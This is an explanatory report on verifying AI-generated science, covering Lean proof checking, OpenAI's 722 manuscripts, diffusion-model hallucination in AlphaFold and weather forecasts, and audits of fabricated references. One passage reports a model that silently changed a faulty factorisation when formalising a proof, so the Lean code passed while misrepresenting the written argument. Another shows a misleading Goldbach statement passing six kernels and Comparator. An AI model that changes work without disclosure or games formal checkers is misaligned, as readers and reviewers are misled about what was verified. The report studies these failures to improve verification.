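The checker also needs the text that contains the evidence. If it can read only a paper's abstract, it cannot confirm a number that appears only in a table in the full text. It may then reject a true claim as unsupported, or accept the claim because the topic matches, without having checked the number.

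### Whether the source is right

A sentence can cite a real paper accurately and still be false. In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a study reporting that ChatGPT had large positive effects on students' performance. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, other papers had cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over concerns about the reliability of its findings. Any of those papers that described the study correctly would have passed both checks above.

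Models often fail to detect retractions. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The researchers note that the model may not have detected the retractions.

A lookup program can easily check references against a database of retractions, but this catches only errors that someone has already found and a publisher has acted on. To find other errors, a reader has to examine the methods, look for independent studies or repeat the work. Several sources that agree are better evidence than one, unless they all took the claim from the same place.

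### How a proof checker works

A program can check a proof without a source or a measurement once someone has written the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean turns the proof into a complete series of small logical steps, and a program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules. The kernel rejects, for example, a step that changes a minus sign to a plus where the rules do not allow it.

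Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it or how. A model may produce a thousand failed attempts before one passes, and that one is as good as a proof by a careful mathematician. A panel of model judges, by contrast, might accept a wrong proof because it is well written.

Proofs can also use results that the kernel has already checked. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

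Until recently, the main obstacle to formal proof was labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, although it ran to 13 million lines. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

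The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid but passed Lean's kernel by exploiting a missing check (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because that version had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix for their kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

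Lean's developers have since made such failures less likely. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that users can run on the same proof. Under close human supervision, Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that its checking rules are consistent. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and does not cover bugs in the software used to build the kernel. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

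### When the formal statement is the wrong one

A proof that passes these kernels almost certainly proves the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A version in Lean might use "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

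This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but much weaker than intended is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built such a statement from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

The trick uses Lean's subtraction for natural numbers, which gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. Suppose the statement requires two primes whose sum minus the target is 0, instead of two primes whose sum equals the target. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even target from 6 upwards. For the target 20, the true difference is 6 − 20 = −14, but Lean gives 0. Karazoupis's statement passed all six kernels used in the test. An ordinary calculation covering 999,998 targets showed that 3 and 3 were correct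 only for the first, 6.

An expert can spot such a trick in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. In a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. According to the post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since a mistaken definition would often have made it false. But a mistake can also make a theorem easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example.

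A theorem can also rest on an extra assumption. Lean lets authors add axioms and use the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of university lecture notes, teaches students to list the axioms behind a theorem and distinguish a full proof from one that depends on something unproved. Comparator, a tool listed in the Lean package index Reservoir, automates part of this check. It confirms that a solution matches the required definitions and uses only permitted axioms. The required statement still has to be the right one, and Karazoupis got an online version of Comparator to accept the misleading Goldbach statement.

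People can overstate even small results. In *The Footprint Moved*, Artificial Wasteland reviewed 26 Lean files behind pages on its own website. All six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean.

### When the written proof is different

Readers usually learn a result from a paper, not from the Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that a correct formal proof does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1.

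When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code passed. The theorem was true, so the result was correct, but a reader who took the code as confirmation of the written argument would have been misled.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m by using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, which makes it weaker. In another step, the paper and the code give different bounds that are hard to compare.

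Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main theorem, which Lean confirmed, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But later work that builds on the paper's m + 4 bound would rely on a step that the Lean code did not check.

They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, so no program can always translate such prose faithfully. Like the earlier impossibility results, this one concerns all possible inputs and does not show how often translation fails in ordinary papers. Experts can still compare a particular paper with its code step by step.

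### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and the company provided Lean versions of many of the proofs. In its notes on the release, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

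OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released the day before. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena confirms that the three withdrawn ones did not. If someone had tried to write the faulty argument in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

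This is weak evidence that formal checking prevents such errors. All three withdrawals came from one error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single error would more likely than not fall among the unformalised papers even if Lean made no difference. Three withdrawals out of 722 is also not an error rate, because it counts only what people had found by then. The way the kernel works is a stronger reason to trust the formalised results.

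A paper can also have Lean code that does not prove its main result. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed the code covered everything, and the Xena post's author suspects the company published before some formalisations were complete.

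The post recommends four checks before relying on AI-generated Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. In November, many of the manuscripts had not yet undergone all four checks, though the author had no reason to expect failures.

Compiling a proof can take more computing power than most readers have. The author first tried to compile the Fermat proof on an ordinary machine, which ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

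### When code runs but tests the wrong thing

Running code can catch some false claims immediately. If a paper reports an average of 4.2 and the code gives 3.7, at least one of the numbers is wrong. But generated code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm, which Kong and colleagues list among the typical failures of automated research.

Suppose an agent tests whether cooling changes a chemical in the brains of mice, using four cooled mice and four warm ones, with ten measurements from each mouse. The agent runs a standard test that treats the 40 measurements in each group as independent. The code runs and gives the same answer every time, but the measurements aren't independent, because those from the same mouse resemble each other.

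The formula for effective votes from the section on shared errors also applies here. If any two measurements from the same mouse have a correlation of 0.9, the ten count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent measurements. Each group's 40 measurements therefore count as about 4.4 independent ones, so the test greatly underestimates how much the averages vary by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, it would report an effect more than half the time when there was none.

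If a model writes an analysis that treats several measurements from the same mouse as independent, rerunning the code cannot expose the mistake. Tests written by the same model may also miss it if they make the same assumption. A better check is to run the analysis on simulated data that contain no effect but still include several similar measurements per mouse. If the analysis finds "significant" effects in half of these datasets, the method is wrong. A second analyst who starts from the raw data and the question, without seeing the first program, can expose other mistakes.

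Even a correct analysis may not support the conclusion drawn from it. For example, Kosmos's conclusion about cooled mice went beyond its data. Testing the conclusion would require a different experiment that measured how fast the cells made each substance.

### When software interprets the experiment

Experimental results also need interpretation, and using a model to interpret them can bring model errors back into an external check. In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Software chose recipes for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

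The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to identify each product. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on its atoms and their arrangement. The software proposed structures and adjusted them until their calculated patterns matched the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A good match supports a structure only if no other plausible structure fits as well.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in a disordered form. In the disordered form, different elements randomly share positions that the predicted crystal assigned to one element each, and the two structures can produce very similar diffraction patterns.

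The robots did make something, and the X-ray measurements were real, but researchers disagreed about what the measurements showed. The A-Lab team acknowledged that a person could do a better refinement than the software, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. Leeman and colleagues called for more reliable automated refinement and for predictions that allow for disorder. A laboratory could also compare each X-ray pattern with those of known disordered compounds before announcing a new compound, and have a specialist review the close cases.

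### Choosing a check

The table lists the best available check for each type of claim. Experimental tests of predicted molecular structures follow in the next section.

| Claim | Best available check | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cited work exists | Search several indexes, then review the flagged references by hand | Whether the work supports the sentence | Low for the search; about a month for 16 people to review 2,530 flags |
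| The source supports the sentence | Read the relevant passage, using a support checker to find suspicious cases | Whether the source is right | A few model calls, plus reading time for doubtful cases |
| The source is right | Look for a retraction, then for independent studies or a repeat of the work | Errors that nobody has found | Low for a lookup; possibly as much as the original study for a repeat |
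| A theorem is true | Check a Lean proof with several kernels and have an expert read the formal statement | Whether the written proof is right | From an AI subscription to a machine with 96 cores, plus expert time for long definitions |
| A written proof is right | Expert review, comparing each step with the formal version | Gaps that the reviewers miss | Days or months of expert time |
| A data analysis is right | Test the code on simulated data and have a second analyst start from the raw data | Whether the data can answer the question | Computing time and a second analyst |
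| A laboratory has made a new material | Measure its structure and compare it with known alternatives | Alternatives that nobody considered | Laboratory time and a specialist |
| An interpretation is right | Run an experiment whose result would differ if the interpretation were false | Other explanations that predict the same result | Often a new study |

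## False detail in predicted molecules and weather forecasts

A model that predicts the shape of a protein gives a position for every atom, even in stretches that have no fixed shape. The output may show a neat spiral where the real molecule is a loose, moving strand. This is a molecular form of confabulation, because the model produces a definite answer without the information to support one. AlphaFold 3 and the weather model GenCast both generate their outputs by diffusion rather than by predicting the next token.

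### How diffusion models fill gaps

To train a diffusion model, developers gradually add random noise to real examples until almost only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse this process. To produce something new, the program starts with pure noise and the network removes a little at a time, moving the output towards something more probable given the training data.

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then used it to generate 100 million new ones. A small share of these fell in the gaps between the clusters, where there was no training data.

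These errors occur because the network has to learn a correction that changes abruptly. Late in the process, a number just below 1.5 should move down towards 1, and a number just above it should move up towards 2. The network learned a smooth approximation of this change, so its corrections near the middle of the gap were too weak and some numbers stayed there. When the team used the exact corrections instead, no numbers landed in the gaps. More training data, more denoising steps and wider gaps all made the errors rarer.

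Similar errors appeared in images. The team trained a model on pictures containing at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of the pictures it generated contained the same shape twice. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced some hands with extra or missing fingers.

While the program removes noise, the network repeatedly estimates the final output. This estimate soon settled for valid outputs but kept changing for false ones, so Aithal and colleagues discarded the outputs whose estimates varied most.

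| Data | False outputs removed | Valid outputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points in 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

If 5% of the shape pictures are false, the filter reduces that share to about 0.3%, but half the pictures it discards are valid. Among the hands the team labelled, it reduces the share with the wrong number of fingers from 31% to about 10%.

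Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, objects that such a filter could discard discoveries. An output that falls between known patterns may be an error or a real structure that nobody has observed. In the shapes experiment, the researchers knew that two squares were wrong because they wrote the rules, but a scientist studying an unfamiliar protein has no such rules.

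The objection is sound, but it is unclear how much it matters in practice. The filter measures how unstable the network's estimates are, not how unusual the output is, and these experiments don't establish whether real discoveries would produce unstable estimates. A laboratory could also set the flagged outputs aside for testing instead of deleting them.

### Whether false detail is inevitable

The inevitability bound described earlier concerns language models, so Rathkopf gives separate arguments for models of molecules and weather. One is that the training data contain little information about most possible outputs. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, while a model may train on a few hundred thousand examples, so most possible outputs are far from anything in the training data.

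But as with text, a model can be right about cases it has never seen if they follow rules it has learned. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The paper also reports that AlphaFold 2 can regularly reach such accuracy even when no similar structure is known.

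A second argument is geometric. Real examples occupy small regions of the space of possible outputs, and a model that moves smoothly between those regions will sometimes produce something that belongs to none of them. The experiments with clustered numbers support this, but they also show that the error rate depends on the data, the gaps between clusters and the number of steps. The argument is therefore a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't establish a minimum rate.

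Rathkopf adds that the errors are likely to look plausible, because models learn local patterns more easily than global ones. AlphaFold 3, for example, came within 3% of its peak accuracy within single chains after 20,000 training steps, but took 60,000 to reach that level for how proteins fit together. Abramson, Adler and colleagues explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024) that each output has sharply defined local structure even when the network's predictions of atom positions are uncertain. Chemically sensible bonds are therefore not evidence that the overall shape is right.

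*Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives an extreme example from brain research, where scientists use diffusion models and recordings of brain activity to reconstruct what a person is looking at. The model can produce a photorealistic picture even when the brain data contribute almost nothing.

### Which errors do harm

Rathkopf (2025) distinguishes harmless errors from "corrosive hallucinations". An error is corrosive if it changes later reasoning, is not a deliberate simplification, and occurs under conditions that nobody can predict.

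If AlphaFold 3 predicts a helix that the protein does not have, and a chemist designs a drug to fit against it, the error affects later reasoning. A generated picture of a cat shows no real animal, but this does not matter to someone who uses thousands of such pictures to study the statistics of cat images.

The second condition excludes distortions that scientists introduce on purpose. For example, a weather model may give one temperature for a large square of land, although the valleys in it are warmer than the hills. Forecasters know this and allow for it. The condition doesn't exclude the false spiral, because nobody introduced it to make a calculation easier.

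The third condition is harder to apply because whether an error is corrosive depends on the user as well as the model. Biologists know that AlphaFold 3 tends to invent structure in disordered regions, the parts of a protein with no stable shape. A chemist who knows that a region is disordered can predict an invented spiral there, but one who doesn't will be misled by it.

This weakens Rathkopf's conclusion that corrosive hallucinations are avoidable. If an error stops being corrosive once people can anticipate it, then any procedure that helps people anticipate errors removes corrosive ones by definition. But the practical value of a procedure depends on how many errors people still fail to anticipate when they use it, which can't be determined from the definition.

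A revised version of the paper drops the requirement that the error mislead anyone. It defines a hallucination as an output that unintentionally misrepresents its subject and originates in the model's own generation, not in its training data or input. Under this definition, a false spiral is still a hallucination after someone spots it, so one can count how many hallucinations a procedure catches.

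### AlphaFold 3 and disordered regions

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* cites an estimate that disordered regions contain 37% to 50% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold 2 usually drew these regions as long, loose ribbons that biologists learned to recognise. AlphaFold 3, which introduced diffusion, tended to fold them into compact shapes.

Abramson and colleagues call this the biggest challenge of the new design. Their main remedy was cross-distillation, which means training one model partly on another's predictions. They added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of the older system, to the training data. Disordered regions appear as extended loops in these structures. According to lecture slides from Princeton University (2026), the added structures covered about 25,000 proteins, each with more than 40 amino acids that experiments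 had failed to locate.

The loops do not accurately depict disordered regions either, since these have no single shape. Cross-distillation instead taught AlphaFold 3 to give an output that users would recognise as a sign of disorder. Training on model output can do harm. When Aithal and colleagues repeatedly trained new models only on images of shapes generated by earlier ones, the share of false images rose with each generation. AlphaFold 3's developers, by contrast, also used real structures and chose predictions that showed the behaviour they wanted.

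AlphaFold 3 produces several candidate structures, 25 in most of the published tests, and ranks them. The ranking penalises overlapping atoms and favours candidates with more surface exposed to water, which loose regions tend to have. In a 2025 abstract, Rathkopf credits theoretical constraints during training, but AlphaFold 3 dropped the training penalties for impossible geometry that AlphaFold 2 used, and it applies explicit physical checks mainly when ranking candidates.

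Abramson and colleagues report that cross-distillation greatly reduced invented structure but did not eliminate it. It is unclear how much remains. The European Bioinformatics Institute's guide *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* describes such errors as quite rare. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review, states that AlphaFold 3 in some cases predicts order for 22% of disordered amino acids. That figure may be too high, because the study behind it seems to have also counted the opposite error, ordered regions predicted to be disordered.

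### What the confidence score measures

AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, for "predicted local distance difference test". The test, described in *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, compares a prediction with a measured structure. It takes pairs of atoms up to 15 ångströms apart in the measured structure and calculates what share of those distances the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The test score is the average of the four shares, so if 40%, 60%, 80% and 96% of the distances pass, the score is 69.

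A new protein has no measured structure, so the system has to predict the score. Rathkopf's 2025 text describes pLDDT as agreement between samples, but a footnote describes it as the output of a trained predictor. The AlphaFold papers support the footnote. In AlphaFold 2, small networks calculate the score for each amino acid. For AlphaFold 3, developers generated complete structures during training, compared them with the real ones, and trained a separate part of the network to predict the errors. Rathkopf's revised version describes this correctly.

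The difference matters because samples can agree and still be wrong, a limitation that semantic entropy shares. For example, the protein cereblon is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when certain drugs bind. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, including in all ten samples of the empty protein. A trained predictor could in principle give such an error a low score, though it may have learned the same mistake.

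Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2's confidence score, pLDDT, on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the model's training data. On average, the score was almost exactly right, with a pLDDT of 90 corresponding to a true score of about 89. Individual predictions could still be considerably better or worse than their scores indicated, because the correlation was 0.76, which means pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's confidence scores also tracked accuracy on new structures.

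These tests cover only atoms that an experiment has located, which leaves out most disordered regions. In a separate test of how well low pLDDT identifies disorder, AlphaFold 2 had an AUROC of 0.897, where 1 is perfect. According to EMBL-EBI, invented structure in AlphaFold 3 predictions usually scores well below 50. The invented structure can look like an ordinary spiral, so someone who views it without the scores misses the main warning.

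### Errors that the score can miss

Some disordered regions receive fairly high scores. *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB* suggests that some of these regions may fold when they bind to another molecule. The predicted shape could then be right only for the bound protein, and users cannot tell from the score whether it applies to the bound or the free state.

Other cases look like plain errors. *Fold or flop* examined AlphaFold 2's predictions for 273 proteins with regions that experiments had shown to be disordered. In the worst groups, which had certain patterns of atomic packing, the system predicted regular structure, mostly long helices, for as many as 80% of the disordered amino acids. Standard quality measures did not detect these errors. The results show that prediction systems invented structure before they used diffusion.

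AlphaFold 3 also gets the handedness of some small molecules wrong. Two molecules can have the same atoms and bonds but be mirror images, like left and right gloves, and a drug may work in only one form. On a test set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, 4.4% of predictions had this error, even though the ranking of candidate predictions penalised it. Ranking cannot remove the error when every candidate has it. But the user has already specified the correct form, so a simple program can compare it with the prediction and reject a mismatch without any confidence score.

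### Weather forecasts

Unlike AlphaFold, weather models usually produce many possible futures. Small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly, so forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each begin slightly differently. Rain in 30 of 100 forecasts suggests a 30% chance of rain, but forecasters have to test such figures against real weather before relying on them. Rathkopf's 2025 example is GenCast, which generates its ensemble by diffusion, without explicit equations for the movement of air. He reports that it matches or exceeds the leading European system on several standard measures.

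His revised paper uses SEEDS instead, a diffusion model that takes a few conventional forecasts and generates hundreds more. A single forecast can be physically impossible even if every number in it looks normal. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm layer has to be thicker to produce the same drop in pressure. A model might predict a temperature and a thickness that are each plausible but cannot occur together. The developers of SEEDS checked for some inconsistencies but could not rule them out in individual forecasts.

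Rathkopf argues that one bad forecast does little harm in an ensemble of 512 if such errors are neither too common nor too similar. The argument works well for ordinary rain but less well for rare events, which are a main reason for wanting large ensembles. If 5 of the 512 forecasts correctly include a cyclone and 10 more include one by mistake, the estimated chance rises from 1% to 3%.

Forecasters can detect such a bias by comparing many forecasts with what happened. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of rain scores 0.09 on a dry day and 0.49 on a wet one. Forecasters can make thousands of these comparisons a year for rain, but very few for cyclones in any one place.

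### When a workflow can make these errors harmless

Rathkopf concludes that science can rely on a model that hallucinates if the surrounding workflow removes or flags its errors. In crystallography, for example, the main software packages delete low-confidence parts of an AlphaFold prediction before using the rest to interpret X-ray data, so users do not have to remember to check the confidence scores. What remains is then tested against the measurements.

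Rathkopf argues that a good track record is not enough, because it covers only conditions like those of the past. AlphaFold's success on proteins that crystallise is weak evidence of its accuracy on regions that never appear in crystals. Researchers need independent knowledge of the subject to tell where the record applies. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado argues that using a model rigorously requires knowing how and why it fails, which is rarely possible with a neural network. Rathkopf replies that knowing when it fails is enough. That is a reasonable answer for disordered regions, which biologists had studied independently for decades, but it offers little help with failures that nobody has yet noticed.

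The workflow also helps only if people follow it. Zakharova argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that scientists mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value and use them for further modelling without testing them, for instance in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. This is a philosopher's argument, not a survey of users, so it does not establish how often people disregard low scores. If Zakharova is right, an error predicted with high confidence could shape months of work before any measurement exposed it.

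A reliable workflow for predicting molecules or weather depends on independent theory, a tested confidence score and later measurement. Language models have close equivalents in a few areas, such as proof checkers in mathematics and programming tests that can give a result within seconds.

All three checks are weaker for most scientific prose. No general theory can rule out a false sentence about a protein the way geometry rules out overlapping atoms. Developers can train a confidence score for text, but the selector that Terven and colleagues built transferred poorly to new questions. AlphaFold's score has a much narrower task, and a large public archive of measured structures supplies the correct answers. A claim in a review article may also go untested for years, or forever, whereas tomorrow's weather will show how accurate today's forecast was without anyone having to arrange a test.

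## How fabricated references enter and stay in the scientific record

Invented references are easier to count than most false statements in scientific prose, because checking one means finding out whether a work exists rather than testing a claim. In May 2026, two research teams published estimates of how many invented references have reached preprints and journals. Both found a steep rise from mid-2024, but one team's estimate for biomedical journals is about 24 times the other's.

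### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated between 2020 and 2025. Three of their collections come from preprint servers: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth is a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly biomedical journal articles. The search had four steps:

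1. A program extracts the title from each reference and searches for it in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It finds a match for 95.1%.
2. A language model sets aside items that are probably not academic works, which leaves 2.33% unmatched.
3. The program extracts the remaining titles again, with more care, and repeats the search. This leaves 1.54%.
4. It looks up the rest on Google Scholar and accepts a reference if there is a clear match or if several papers cite a work with that title.

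Some of the references still unmatched at the end are real works that the indexes lack or whose titles the program garbled, a problem Xu and colleagues' lookup program also had. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not label any particular reference as invented. They treat the unmatched share before 2023, when few authors used language models, as the normal level of error and count only the excess. If, for example, 0.50% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 0.77% later, they would estimate that 0.27% of the later references were invented.

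The estimate is valid only if ordinary errors stayed at the same level. It would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more works that the indexes miss. Two findings make this less likely to be the main explanation for the rise in unmatched references. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four collections, although they cover different fields and their references came from different software. Within arXiv, fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (correlation 0.44).

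| Collection | Papers examined | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last monthly number covers all of PubMed Central, not just the sample. It makes up nearly two thirds of the total, so most of these references were in journal articles, not preprints. Assuming the trends continued from September to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections. They consider this a lower bound, partly because the search counts a reference as real if its title exists, even when the listed authors are wrong.

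The rise in unmatched references is spread across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points. A journal that rejected only the worst manuscripts would therefore miss most of the problem. Zhao and colleagues think many authors accept a mix of real and invented references from a language model without checking them all.

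Papers with invented references tended to have senior authors who had published less. On arXiv, these senior authors had 62% fewer earlier papers than authors on comparable papers, and in PubMed Central 27% fewer. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references. The invented references often name prominent scientists. When the listed names belonged to real researchers, they had 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. A familiar name probably makes an invented reference harder for a reviewer to notice.

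### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen manuscripts before posting them, though they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these were invented, more than four times the share in accepted manuscripts. The moderators thus removed many invented references by rejecting papers with other faults. But they accept far more papers than they reject, and an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still reached the site.

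Peer review removed even fewer invented references. The team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some of those references may have been real works that the search missed, and authors would have had no reason to remove them.

A journal's impact was only a limited guide to its rate of invented references. The rate was markedly higher in the lowest-impact tenth of journals and markedly lower in the highest-impact tenth, but in between it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

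### The *Lancet* audit and the gap between the estimates

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the second audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter to *The Lancet*. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they screened 2,471,758 openly licensed papers from PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, but the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number the US National Library of Medicine gives each work in its PubMed index.

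CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how a team checked references for fabrication. Software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. If the two differed, the software applied further filters and then searched four databases for the cited work. The team counted the reference as fabricated if no database contained the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but had the wrong identifier. The system's precision was 91%, so about 9 in 100 references it flagged as fabricated were not.

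*谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; Li and Mei, 2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to Lin's interview with Topaz, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?", 2026).

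Zhao and colleagues' figures imply a much higher rate. Their PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, and if 0.27% of those are invented, that is about 0.14 per paper, or roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. This figure is for August 2025, several months before the *Lancet* team's peak, so the gap between the two rates in the same month is probably even wider.

The requirement for an identifier may explain much of the gap. A work that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the *Lancet* audit only if it carried a real work's number. This can happen when a model supplies a plausible identifier. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health and found that 35 of its 176 citations were invented. GPT-4o gave 33 of these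 a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles. Of those DOIs, 21 belonged to unrelated articles and 12 did not work. A reader commenting under the Retraction Watch article suggested that publishers' or PubMed Central's software may also attach the number of a similar-looking paper.

Topaz and colleagues excluded 28.5 million references, about 11.5 per paper. If 1.2% of them were invented, that alone would produce Zhao and colleagues' rate. The exclusion is therefore large enough to matter, though this calculation does not establish that so many were invented. The filters may also have removed some invented references. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated precision but not recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system found.

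The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum. It is based on specific references in specific papers, so editors can check and correct them. Zhao and colleagues' figure is the better guide to the total, but it depends on the pre-2023 baseline, and editors cannot use it to find which references to remove. Neither estimate is a count of false statements, because an author can attach an invented reference to a true sentence. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the *Lancet* audit for not separating references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones.

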